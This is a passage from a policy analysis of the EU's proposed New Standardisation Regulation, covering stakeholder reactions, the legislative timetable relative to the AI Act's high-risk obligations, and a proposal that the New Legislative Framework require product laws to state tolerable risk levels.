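Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the savings from the proposal at €300 million a year. The planned new average of four years per standard is reasonable for lifts. At that pace, if the Commission requested a standard for the most advanced AI models in January 2027, it would be ready at the start of 2031.

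### Reactions and timetable

CEN and CENELEC support the goal of faster standards but believe that several elements of the proposal could weaken the system it is meant to improve. They want reform to strengthen that system without fragmenting it. By contrast, Adach, writing for the open-source technology association OpenForum Europe, welcomes the proposal and expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly. Adach also says that the proposal includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. The centre might house the permanent expertise that ANEC wants, if legislators gave it that task.

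Small firms have mixed views on the proposed New Standardisation Regulation. Their European association, SMEunited, argues that the proposal risks reducing their role to work that supports EU legislation, when they also need standards to compete (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). On 3 December, SMEunited, Small Business Standards and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's objectives and called for stronger representation (Peixoto, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). These arguments concern small firms' role in standardisation and do not address the level of risk.

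Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal, COM(2026) 780. It will go to the ministers in the Competitiveness Council, according to the Dutch government's November briefing to its parliament, copied in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). The 2012 Regulation took almost seventeen months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the new one would be adopted in early 2028, after the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses have begun.

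### The European Product Act

The Commission had planned this reform as one of three parts of a European Product Act. Its 2026 work programme announced reviews of the Standardisation Regulation and the New Legislative Framework (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026)), and new rules on market surveillance were to be the third part. In mid-2026, KAN still expected the standardisation proposal at the end of September as part of that package, with the other two revisions running in parallel (*Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*). The October proposal replaces only the Standardisation Regulation, and the account in EUbusiness mentions no companion proposal.

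Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, supported reforming the three laws as a single package because they depend on one another. *European Product Act*, a paper by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, also supported aligning the reforms and recommended combining them into two legal acts.

The New Legislative Framework is the natural place for a rule about tolerable risk, because it contains the model provisions that legislators copy into product laws. It almost has such a rule already. Article 3 of the 2008 decision states that product legislation should confine itself to essential requirements "determining the level" of protection of the public interest. On a plain reading, legislators set that level and standards bodies work out how to reach it.

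The decision is only a template, so legislators can depart from it in any new law, as they did in Articles 9 and 55 of the AI Act. A revised framework could make departures harder by requiring every new product law to state the tolerable risk or name the public body that will set it, and by having the Regulatory Scrutiny Board check this, as BEUC suggested. Because the AI Act is already in force, legislators would have to amend it separately before such a rule could apply to Article 55.
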